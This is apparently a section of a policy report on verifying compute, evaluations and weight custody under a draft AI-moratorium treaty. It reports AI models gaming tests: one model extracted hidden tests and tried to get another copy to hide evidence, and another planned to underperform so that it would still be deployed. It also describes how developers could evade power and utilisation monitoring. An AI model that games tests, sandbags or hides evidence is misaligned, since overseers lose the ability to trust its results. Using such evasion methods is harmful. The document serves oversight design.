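The declared training comes to 6.79 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the limit. However, the unexplained day could have supplied more compute than the draft treaty allows for post-training. Inspectors would ask for that day's logs, and for the error records and repair notes behind the other entries.

Instead of inventing crashes, a dishonest developer can more easily claim that training took all 52 days at 34.6% utilisation rather than 45 days at 40%. The hardware formula then gives exactly 6.3 × 10^24, with no seven-day gap to explain. The agreement between the two methods proves nothing here, because the developer calculated the utilisation by dividing the answer from the first formula by the chips' peak output. The comparison is useful only if inspectors get the utilisation from another source.

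### How much error to allow

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and document their assumptions. One reason for the allowance is that developers may have to estimate compute before training ends.

This margin makes sense for sorting models into classes. If the developer of the example run reports 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.4 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24. That whole range is below the Commission's threshold of 10^25, so the error doesn't change the model's classification. A mistake near the threshold is also fairly easy to correct. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model reaches the threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models and should not be classified with them.

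For a final report, 30% is far too much. It amounts to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to hide a run at nearly twice the Strict Threshold. The right margin depends on what the Treaty body wants to notice:

| What inspectors want to notice | FLOP | Share of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| A second run at the Strict Threshold | 10^24 | 16% |
| Use beyond the permit | 0.7 × 10^24 | 11% |
| A run at the post-training limit | 10^23 | 1.6% |
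| A run at the Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | 0.16% |

A margin of about 1% seems workable for the developer's count of its own training operations. By the end of the run, the developer knows the model's design and has a log of every step, so it can calculate the count mostly from its records.

Cluster time that the developer cannot explain needs a separate limit. The 4,096 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP in 17 hours at the run's normal speed, or in about 7 hours using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed. Seven hours of unexplained time would be a sensible threshold for asking questions. Exceeding it should not bring an automatic penalty, because honest developers with messy records will sometimes do so. Catching a hidden run at the Monitored Threshold would require the developer to account for every gap of about 40 minutes, which is probably too demanding for a cluster this size.

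### Checking the time and the speed

Article VII of the draft treaty allows continuous checks on how large clusters use their chips. The methods include resident inspectors, cameras, workload declarations, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work.

Length of use is the easiest part to establish. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the supply to each server and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so the unit is familiar.

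Inspectors can measure utilisation by having part of the run repeated on the same cluster and timing it. If the developer claims that training took 52 days but it really took 45, the work declared for one day will take less than 21 hours to repeat. The partial re-runs that check where the weights came from would provide this timing with little extra work. The developer could cheat by using slower code in the re-run, so inspectors also need to know how fast the work should go.

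Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best achievable utilisation from similar runs or from a theoretical model of the workload. They say around 50% is already common in training. But if inspectors applied 50% to an honest developer that achieved 40%, they would calculate that 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP were missing from its 45-day run. Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding false alarms like this by helping slower developers become more efficient. They expect this to be politically awkward because it could mean giving useful know-how to a rival country.

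A timed re-run can expose secret work spread thinly across the whole period. If the developer did the secret work in solid blocks and declared those hours as ordinary training, inspectors would need to test hours at random. A 52-day period has 1,248 hours. If 168 of them are false, inspectors who re-run 21 hours have a 95% chance of picking at least one false hour. If only 24 are false, they need to re-run about 146 hours, or 12% of the period, for the same chance. These odds assume that a re-run always exposes a false hour, which is doubtful given the known forgeries.

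The developer would also have to save a full checkpoint every hour, because inspectors need a starting point for each re-run. If the inspectors chose their sample once a day, the developer would need to store only about 24 terabytes at a time.

### What power and chip records can add

Power records are only a limited check on the compute figure. Chips can't run without electricity, but the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. A developer can reduce the energy its declared work uses and use the energy saved for other work.

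*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much hidden work power records could miss, using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. In the worst case, the records could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' peak capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. It is an upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity without changing the total energy.

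With the tightest extra restrictions considered, including re-runs of the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. At peak speed, the example cluster could perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 52 days, and 5.9% of that is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the result also held for a large H100 cluster, even these restrictions would leave enough compute for a run at the Strict Threshold. Power records can therefore only supplement the other checks.

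Inspectors can use network records to check another part of the developer's account. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. If the developer says it spent a day and a half on final tests but the network was as busy as during training, inspectors have reason to look closer.

The chips' own sensors could help with the same question. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that looks for training in nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. It takes the readings once a second without measurably slowing the work, and does not need access to the code, data or weights. The paper reports that an earlier method, which used a detailed profiling tool, made the work 13 to 54 times slower. But the developer controls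 the hardware that produces the readings, and Kimpson and colleagues note that such programs become less accurate when a developer disguises its work.

Future hardware might count the compute itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor beside each chip that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much compute went into it. Adding up the receipts from the random starting weights to the final ones gives the total for the run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes also recording the hash and size of any data from outside, and estimates that a log covering a million sources would take about 30 megabytes. The receipts would largely remove the need to guess the utilisation. They would not show how much compute went into a teacher model trained elsewhere, but inspectors could see from the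 log which dataset to ask about. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five more years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret.

### Whether compute says enough about the model

Critics of compute thresholds object that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Sara Hooker set out the limitations of such thresholds in 2024. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites her work to support the claim that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only compute. It also reports Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 FLOP.

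The objection is largely right about capability. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly. A student model may also owe much of its ability to a teacher whose training isn't counted in the total. But Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Compute therefore still matters, but a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is weak evidence that the example model is safe.

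The final report also needs the figure for a reason that does not depend on any link between compute and capability. The permit let the developer use 4,096 chips for one purpose. If a week of chip time is unaccounted for, the developer may have trained a second model that nobody has examined, and the Treaty body needs to find out whether it did, regardless of what the first model can do.

However, this kind of accounting can't detect small experiments. The example cluster could perform 10^21 FLOP in about ten minutes, so an experiment of the size Barnett describes would be smaller than the rounding error in any realistic report. To find such experiments, inspectors would have to rely on other methods in Scher's catalogue, such as reviews of training code, interviews and whistleblowers.

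## The final evaluation results

The compute figure shows how large a run was, but the Treaty body needs test results to learn what the finished model can do. A score alone is a poor guide to the model's abilities. In two evaluations published in 2026, a single model got very different results depending on how the testers scored its answers or what software they ran it with.

### Three time horizons for one model

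METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon* on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

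In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

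| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

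Suppose the example model attempts an eight-hour task 40 times. It succeeds honestly 16 times, cheats eight times and fails 16 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the permit required tighter storage of the weights at a success rate of 50%, the scoring rule would determine whether that requirement applied.

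Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much the model can do without cheating. It makes less sense for a regulator worried about break-ins, because a model that finds and extracts hidden source code has shown a relevant skill. A final report should give the result under all three rules, the number of cheating attempts, and a description of each kind.

The report should also say who ran the tests, on what terms, and which findings rest on the developer's own figures, since a treaty inspector would want to know. METR evaluated OpenAI's Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR judged that Sol could not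 fully automate AI research, but it had no reliable time-horizon estimate, so it based this judgment partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Two scores from one set of weights

A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software that presents each problem, passes back the model's answers and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how GPT-6 Astra did with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers could solve all of the games.

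With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 62.7%, at maximum reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

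Reasoning effort mattered a great deal on the Standard harness, where low effort reduced the score to 17.5%. It mattered very little on the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Readers can easily confuse the two. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison.

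The higher score matters more for custody of the weights, because whoever has the file can choose the harness, and a thief has no reason to pick the weaker one.

### What a result needs to state

The table shows how the developer of the example run might record one result. The entries are invented.

| Detail | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|
| Weights | Version without safety training, 16-bit, with the hash listed in the final report |
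| Tools | Code sandbox and search engine; name and version of the harness |
| Effort | Up to 2 million tokens per attempt, five attempts per task, three weeks spent improving the prompts |
| Safeguards | Output filters off |
| Scoring | Cheating attempts counted separately; success rate under all three rules |
| Testers | Treaty body staff, who could read the model's reasoning; the developer could correct errors but not block findings |
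| Date | Second and third weeks after training ended |

The entry for safeguards needs particular care because some safeguards would not come with a stolen copy of the weights. Safety training changes the weights themselves, but other safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers, are separate programs on the developer's servers. A test with the filters on shows what a customer can get from the model, but inspectors need a test with the filters off to judge what a thief could do. METR received both Sol's final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual restrictions.

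### Can one final evaluation settle the risk?

A developer might argue that these results need filing only once, because the weights no longer change after training and what they can do is therefore fixed. On this view, if good testers with full access have found the most the model can do, their result is an upper limit for as long as the file exists. The Treaty body could then set the storage rules once and leave the developer alone.

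The argument depends on tests finding the most a model can do, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model took fewer covert actions when its written reasoning identified the situation as a test. That is evidence about conduct, but another of their tests bears directly on ability. After reading that a model that scored too high in chemistry would not be deployed, o3 planned in its reasoning to answer some questions wrongly.

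METR saw similar awareness in 2026. Sol reasoned at length about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR does not report that Sol underperformed on purpose. It found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks testers cannot settle this before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

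Testers can counter deliberate underperformance by training the model further. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back. This is encouraging for tasks that people can demonstrate well, but it helps less when the model may be able to do something the testers can't.

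A test can also understate a model's ability if its tasks are too easy. METR's tasks could not measure a horizon of 270 hours, and Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. A final report should label results like these as lower limits on ability.

A result from July 2026 counts against the other assumption, that fixed weights have fixed capability. A month after METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings kept Sol's earlier reasoning available and compressed long conversations. With both enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

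Outsiders can find such improvements too. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, claim that their harness raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. A vendor's claim about its own product deserves some caution, but if this one is even roughly right, people without access to the weights changed what the model could do in practice.

A defender of the single evaluation could reply that the ability was always in the weights and the new tools only revealed it, but this keeps the second assumption by giving up the first. If a model's capability means the most it could do with any tools, no test at the end of the run can find it, because some of those tools don't exist yet. Defining capability as what the model can do with today's tools makes it measurable, but the result will go out of date.

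It is harder to say how quickly the final evaluation goes out of date. Puzzle games are very different from weapons or cyberattacks, and much of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from giving the models back a kind of memory that the Standard harness had withheld. If testers had used the best available tools from the start, later gains would probably have been smaller. I would still expect some gains over the years that a developer might keep the file.

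### A duty to amend the report

The developer should therefore have to amend the final report when its test results no longer hold. Suppose the example model scores 35% in March on a test of planning laboratory work, and the permit requires stricter storage at 50% or above. In September someone publishes a better harness, and the model scores 58% with it, although the file and its hash have not changed. The amendment would add the new score, the harness and the date, and the Treaty body could then order the developer to move every copy to a more secure site.

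Better tools would be the most common reason for an amendment. The developer should also have to amend the report if it discovers that the model cheated or underperformed in the original tests, or if a serious incident reveals an ability that the tests missed.

The direct cost of repeating the tests is moderate for a large developer. The 12 Astra runs in ARC Prize's table, at six levels of reasoning effort on each harness, cost about $359,000 in total. Repeating these runs every three months would cost about $1.4 million a year, and they cover only one of the many tests in a full evaluation. The example model is probably much smaller than Astra and so cheaper to run. A hospital group with one exempted model might still find the bill hard to justify, and could reasonably ask the Treaty body to pay for repeat tests.

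The effect on incentives worries me more. A developer that has to report every improvement, and may lose some freedom to use the model as a result, has a reason to stop looking for improvements. It also cannot keep track of every harness that other people publish. Under a workable rule, the Treaty body would choose the tools and repeat the tests once a year. The draft treaty's power to require tests of declared models seems to allow this. Between those tests, the developer would have to report only what it learned itself or what someone brought to its attention. The duty would end when the developer had deleted every copy of the model.

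### What current law asks for

Several laws and proposals already require a report on a finished model, though none of them was written for a moratorium.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closest to the table above. Companies that sign it must send the Commission's AI Office a *Model Report* before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In the report, they must explain how they ran and scored their tests and how they elicited the model's capabilities, and include random samples of its inputs and outputs. They must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, and the Code lists added tools and more computing power at the time of use as possible causes. For their most capable models, they must generally send an update at least every six months.

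American laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has a similar list for the report that a developer must publish when it deploys a model. The report must state the model's release date, but it need not state the test date, the harness or the scoring rule. A developer could publish any of METR's three figures for Sol, as long as it did not knowingly create a false impression. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

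| Text | Status in December 2026 | Update after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use by the companies that signed it | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | New report for a substantially modified model |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | New report after a substantial modification; supplement if an earlier finding fails |
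| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | No public text as of mid-October | Unknown |

The FRONTIER Act's supplement is the nearest American equivalent of a duty to amend. The bill would require licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" invalidated an earlier finding of acceptable risk, the assessor would have seven days to report it. The developer would then have seven days to tell the assessor what it planned to do. A harness built by a third party could trigger this report. It would probably not trigger a new deployment report from the developer, because the bill defines a substantial modification as a change in how the model is deployed.

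These details may change. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would not override stricter state laws. The full text was not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the new Democratic majorities will do about AI.

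The executive branch's own arrangement is hard to assess from outside. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, according to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still not public and that even which models it covers was unclear. Earlier testing agreements between the government and two developers,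 Anthropic and OpenAI, also made no provision for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The example run would probably not be covered by any of the reporting laws in the table. It used about a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the two state laws and the FRONTIER Act begin to apply, and it is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Even for a larger run, the main report is due only when the developer releases the model or puts it on the market. A safety institute that trained a dangerous model to study it, and never released it, would not have to file that report.

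## Where the weights are kept and how many copies exist

The developer must state in a custody declaration where the weights are and who has them. This is hard because several parties can have some control over the same file, and one model can count as a single copy or as several hundred.

### Owner, holder, key holder and user

"Custody" can mean any of four relationships to a model's weights. The owner has the legal right to decide what happens to them. The holder has the file containing them on its equipment or premises. If the file is encrypted, the key holder can make it readable. The user can get answers from the model, perhaps without having the file. A developer that keeps everything on its own servers fills all four roles, but many developers rent servers from another company, which is then the holder.

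If the developer of the example run rents its servers from a cloud company, the developer owns the weights but the cloud company holds them, on disks in its building. Even if the developer keeps the encryption keys, a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which leaves them readable in the memory of the cloud company's machines. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by using special hardware to shield data from whoever operates the machine. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists it as a security measure to be used "as appropriate".

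Some developers give up more control than this. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to other companies' models. According to its documentation, Amazon copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter. Amazon therefore controls access to that copy, although the developer still owns the weights.

A government institute that tests the example model could have one of three quite different arrangements:

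| Arrangement | Holder | Key holder | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents cloud servers | Cloud company | Developer, cloud company or both | Developer and its customers |
| Institute receives the file and the keys | Institute | Institute | Institute |
| Institute receives a locked server | Institute | Developer | Institute, while the developer allows it |
| Institute tests the model over the internet | Developer | Developer | Institute |

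The developer owns the weights in every row of the table. Giving the institute a locked server while the developer holds the keys protects the weights better than giving it the file and the keys, because a thief who took the server would still need the keys. But the developer could then cut off the institute's access halfway through an embarrassing test. The permit should therefore forbid the developer to withdraw the keys without the Treaty body's consent.

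A custody declaration should name the disk holder and the key holder for every copy, and name the owner once. An inspector needs the disk holder's address to examine the disk, but an official may need to reach the key holder to stop the model running. The declaration needn't list people who only use the model over the internet, since they don't have a copy of the weights.

Developers can also split a key among several people so that, for example, it takes any two of three directors to unlock the file. The declaration should then list all three directors and the number needed to unlock it.

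### What counts as a copy

The developer of the example run keeps the final weights at three storage sites. A storage company holds two backup tapes in a vault, and two outside evaluators have the file for testing. The developer also runs 400 *replicas* to serve customers. These are identical running copies that share the incoming requests. Each replica needs two H100s, so the replicas fill 100 servers with eight chips each. The number of replicas changes hourly with demand.

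Asked how many copies exist, the developer could honestly give any of these answers:

| What is counted | Count |
|---|---|
| Different sets of final weights | 1 |
| Organisations holding the file | 4 |
| Stored copies | 7 |
| Disks and tapes, if each storage site keeps the file on three disks | 13 |
| Stored copies, if each server also keeps the file on its own disk | 107 |
| Stored and running copies, without the server disks | 407 |
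| Stored and running copies, with the server disks | 507 |

The figure of 13 arises because large storage systems often keep the same file on several disks in case one fails. Users don't see these duplicates, and deleting the file normally removes them all. A stored copy could therefore be defined as a complete set of weights that remains when the power is off and must be deleted separately. Under this definition, the three disks at one site count as one copy and the two tapes in the vault count as two.

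Operators often keep the weights on each server's disk so that the server can restart quickly. These copies should count, because someone would have to clear each disk separately and a technician could carry any of them out of the building. The developer can avoid declaring 107 copies by having the servers load the weights over the network straight into memory. This is consistent with the Code of Practice, which calls for decrypting weights only into memory that doesn't keep its contents.

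Encrypted copies should count too. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so someone could write it on paper and use it to decrypt the file years later. Encryption makes deletion easier, because destroying every copy of the key makes every copy encrypted with it useless at once.

If the developer keeps half the weights at one site and half at another, neither half is enough to run the model, but anyone who obtains both has a full copy. The declaration should list this as one stored copy at two sites. Running copies should be counted the same way. Each chip in a replica holds half the weights, so the 800 chips hold 400 copies.

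The 60 checkpoints are different sets of weights, so they need their own list. If the developer added them to the seven stored copies and reported 67, a later count of 66 could mean either that it had deleted an old checkpoint or that a backup of the final model was missing. The base model and the version without safety training need separate entries for the same reason. The evaluators may well have the version without safety training, in which case the developer would declare five copies of one file and two of another.

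### Which counts to declare

The Treaty body should ask for the exact number of stored copies and the site, holder and key holder of each. Stored copies are few, seldom move, and last until someone deletes them.

The developer should declare the highest and average number of copies running during the period, and the clusters that ran them, because an exact count would be out of date within the hour. The highest number shows how many chips were serving the model at the busiest moment, and the average shows how heavily the developer used it. If the highest number stays at 400 but the average rises from 150 to 300, the developer is using the model about twice as much, and the Treaty body may want to ask about it.

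The example developer's entries, all invented, might look like this:

| Item | Number | Place | Holder | Key holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copies | 3 | Sites A, B and C | Developer | Developer |
| Backup tapes | 2 | Vault D | Storage company | Developer |
| Evaluation copies | 2 | Institute E, laboratory F | Each evaluator | Each evaluator |
| Running copies | Peak 400, average 250 | Site A | Developer | Developer |
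| Full checkpoints | 60, one copy of each | Site C | Developer | Developer |

These entries record only what the developer claims, and whether inspectors could check the numbers is a separate problem. The list would also help a thief, so the Treaty body would have to restrict who could read it.

### What the United States asked for

The American government once required companies to report on the custody of model weights. In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing powerful general models. Under Section 4.2, companies had to report the "ownership and possession" of the weights and how they protected the weights from intruders and hackers. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26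 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

The order thus distinguished the owner of the weights from the holder, but it did not mention keys or the number of copies. It also did not expressly require anyone to report where the weights were, although the next clause required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location. The MIRI draft has the same gap.

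Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024), which it expected to apply to no more than 15 companies at first. Each company would notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations or any large new cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the ownership and possession of weights, in the same words as the order. The list of topics was open-ended, so Commerce could have added a question about the number of copies, but the proposal did not include one.

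The rule appears never to have taken effect. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that told Commerce to write it, and the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* also describes the order as repealed. AGORA's database entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised, though it relies on a copy from November 2024. The US government's *Regulatory Reform Report* names nine actions that Commerce completed in the 2025 fiscal year under a later Trump order on regulation, and this rule is not among them. These sources do not show that Commerce formally withdrew the proposal.

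### The European registry and who sees it

The Code of Practice comes much closer to a custody declaration. For weights that a company has not released, it sets the goal of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The listed method is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored", but a company may use another method that achieves the same goal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, so each has committed to keeping such a registry or an equivalent.

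The registry is for the company's own use, and no clause requires the company to send it to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office instead receives the Code of Practice's Model Report, which must describe all the security measures and how they meet the company's security goal. An official who reads the report should therefore learn that a registry exists, but not how many copies it lists or where they are.

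The AI Office could probably obtain the registry by asking. Companies must keep track of their measures for reducing risk, which the Code defines to include security measures, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they are following the Code. The AI Act also lets the Commission request information it needs to assess compliance. But an official who sees the registry once, during an investigation, can't compare it with an earlier version unless the company kept one. A custody regime needs a series of dated declarations, and a company that already maintains the registry could produce them with little extra work.

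The Code exempts a model from its security rules if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. The example model might well qualify, since developers have openly published models trained with about as much compute. The Treaty body may want to copy this exemption, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It would be safer to waive custody declarations only if the final tests show that the model is no better than the free models at any of the dangerous tasks on the Treaty body's list. A medical model, for example, could be worse than the free models at nearly everything and still be better at designing proteins.

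### Exempted nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are a precedent for declaring something that is exempt from the main controls. A state under comprehensive safeguards can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to exempt small amounts of material, for example up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The agency then stops regular accounting for that material.

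Article 2 of the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, requires the state to resume reporting on exempted material by declaring its quantities, uses and locations. A related clause covers larger amounts exempted for non-nuclear uses and accepts estimates of the quantity instead of detailed accounting. The state updates both declarations by 15 May each year.

If a kilogram of exempted plutonium needs a declared location, the weights from an exempted training run seem to need one too. The nuclear exemption covers material that regulators consider too small in quantity or too harmless to follow closely, while a training exemption allows a training run that would otherwise be forbidden because of its size.

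The comparison with nuclear material is weaker on quantity. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a state with one kilogram does not have enough. But a thief who steals one copy of the weights has the whole model and can make more copies. Seven copies are more dangerous than one mainly because there are more places to steal from, so a custody declaration should be stricter about locations than about the number of copies.

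### The case for fewer copies

Security experts advise developers to keep few copies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, recommends centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and reducing the number of people who can reach them. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses these levels, and the Code of Practice cites the report as relevant guidance. But the Code does not limit the number of copies, so a company could list 500 in its registry and still comply, as long as it protected them all.

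A rough calculation supports the advice. Assume that each stored copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 6.8% with seven copies and 66% with 107. If each copy also has a 1% chance of being destroyed by accident, the chance of losing every copy in the same year is one in 10,000 with two copies and one in a million with three. Each copy after the third adds almost no protection against accidents but still increases the risk of theft.

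The risks to different copies are not independent. If one corrupt administrator has access to all three storage sites, closing two of them would achieve little, and the number of people with access could matter more than the number of copies. A flood or a software error can also destroy several copies at once, so the backups should be far apart and at least one should be offline.

Commercial pressure works against keeping the weights in one place. Customers want quick answers from a nearby data centre, and many prefer to buy through the cloud company they already use. By 2025 Anthropic was selling access to its models through both Amazon's and Google's clouds.

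Developers have said more publicly about controlling access to weights than about reducing the number of copies. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls for its most protected models, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It also limited the rate at which data could leave the systems that held them. At ten megabits per second, the example model's 140 GB file would take 31 hours to leave, compared with 19 minutes on an ordinary office connection, which might give security staff time to notice. A thief who first made a 4-bit copy of about 44 GB would need just under ten hours. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was keeping some of its technology on offline computers and blocking internet connections unless staff had specifically approved them. Neither account includes the number of copies.

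A moratorium authority could limit the number of stored copies in the permit. Five might be reasonable for the example run, with three for the developer and two for evaluators. The developer would have to give up two copies or explain why it needed them, and that discussion is more useful before the run than after a theft.

### Fixed dates or events

A custody declaration could be due on fixed dates or whenever something changes. Existing texts use both approaches:

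| Text | Routine report | Report after or before an event |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, for chips | At least every 90 days | 14 days' notice before chips move |
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Every quarter | None |
| Code of Practice | Every six months for the most capable models | After a material change; within five days of learning of a serious breach, including stolen weights |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, for exempted material | Every year | None |

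Declarations made on fixed dates can miss copies that exist only between those dates. A developer could copy the weights the day after a declaration, keep the copy in another country for 80 days, delete it, and truthfully report the same number of copies both times. If each declaration also listed all copies made and deleted since the last one, it would include these temporary copies, at least when the developer is honest.

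Event reports give faster notice than reports due on fixed dates, but if none arrives for a year, the Treaty body can't tell whether nothing has moved or the person who used to file the reports has left. With fixed dates, someone has to sign a statement that nothing has changed, and can face a penalty if it was false. Commerce's proposal likewise required companies with nothing to report to say so each quarter.

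Event reports would also be useless for running copies. If each of the 400 replicas restarted once a day, the developer would have to send 36,000 notices in 90 days.

The Treaty body could ask for a full declaration every 90 days and an immediate notice of a few important events, such as a new site, a new holder or key holder, or a suspected theft. The example developer might send two or three such notices a year. It could report the replacement of a worn-out backup tape in the next full declaration. The Code's six-monthly update would not be enough on its own, because a company can skip it if the model's capabilities haven't changed, even if the company has made new copies of the weights.

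### When the duty ends

Under the Code, a company must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. This is a sensible basic rule for custody declarations too. Nuclear safeguards similarly end when the material has been used up or has become practically impossible to recover.

The Commerce proposal ties the reporting duty to training instead of to the weights file, so the duty can end while a company still has the weights. A company that stopped training large models and acquiring large clusters would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop reporting. If it reported its last run on 15 April 2027, its last confirmation would be due on 15 January 2029. It could still have the weights in 2035, but the proposal would not require it to report on them again unless it started another large training run or acquired another large cluster.

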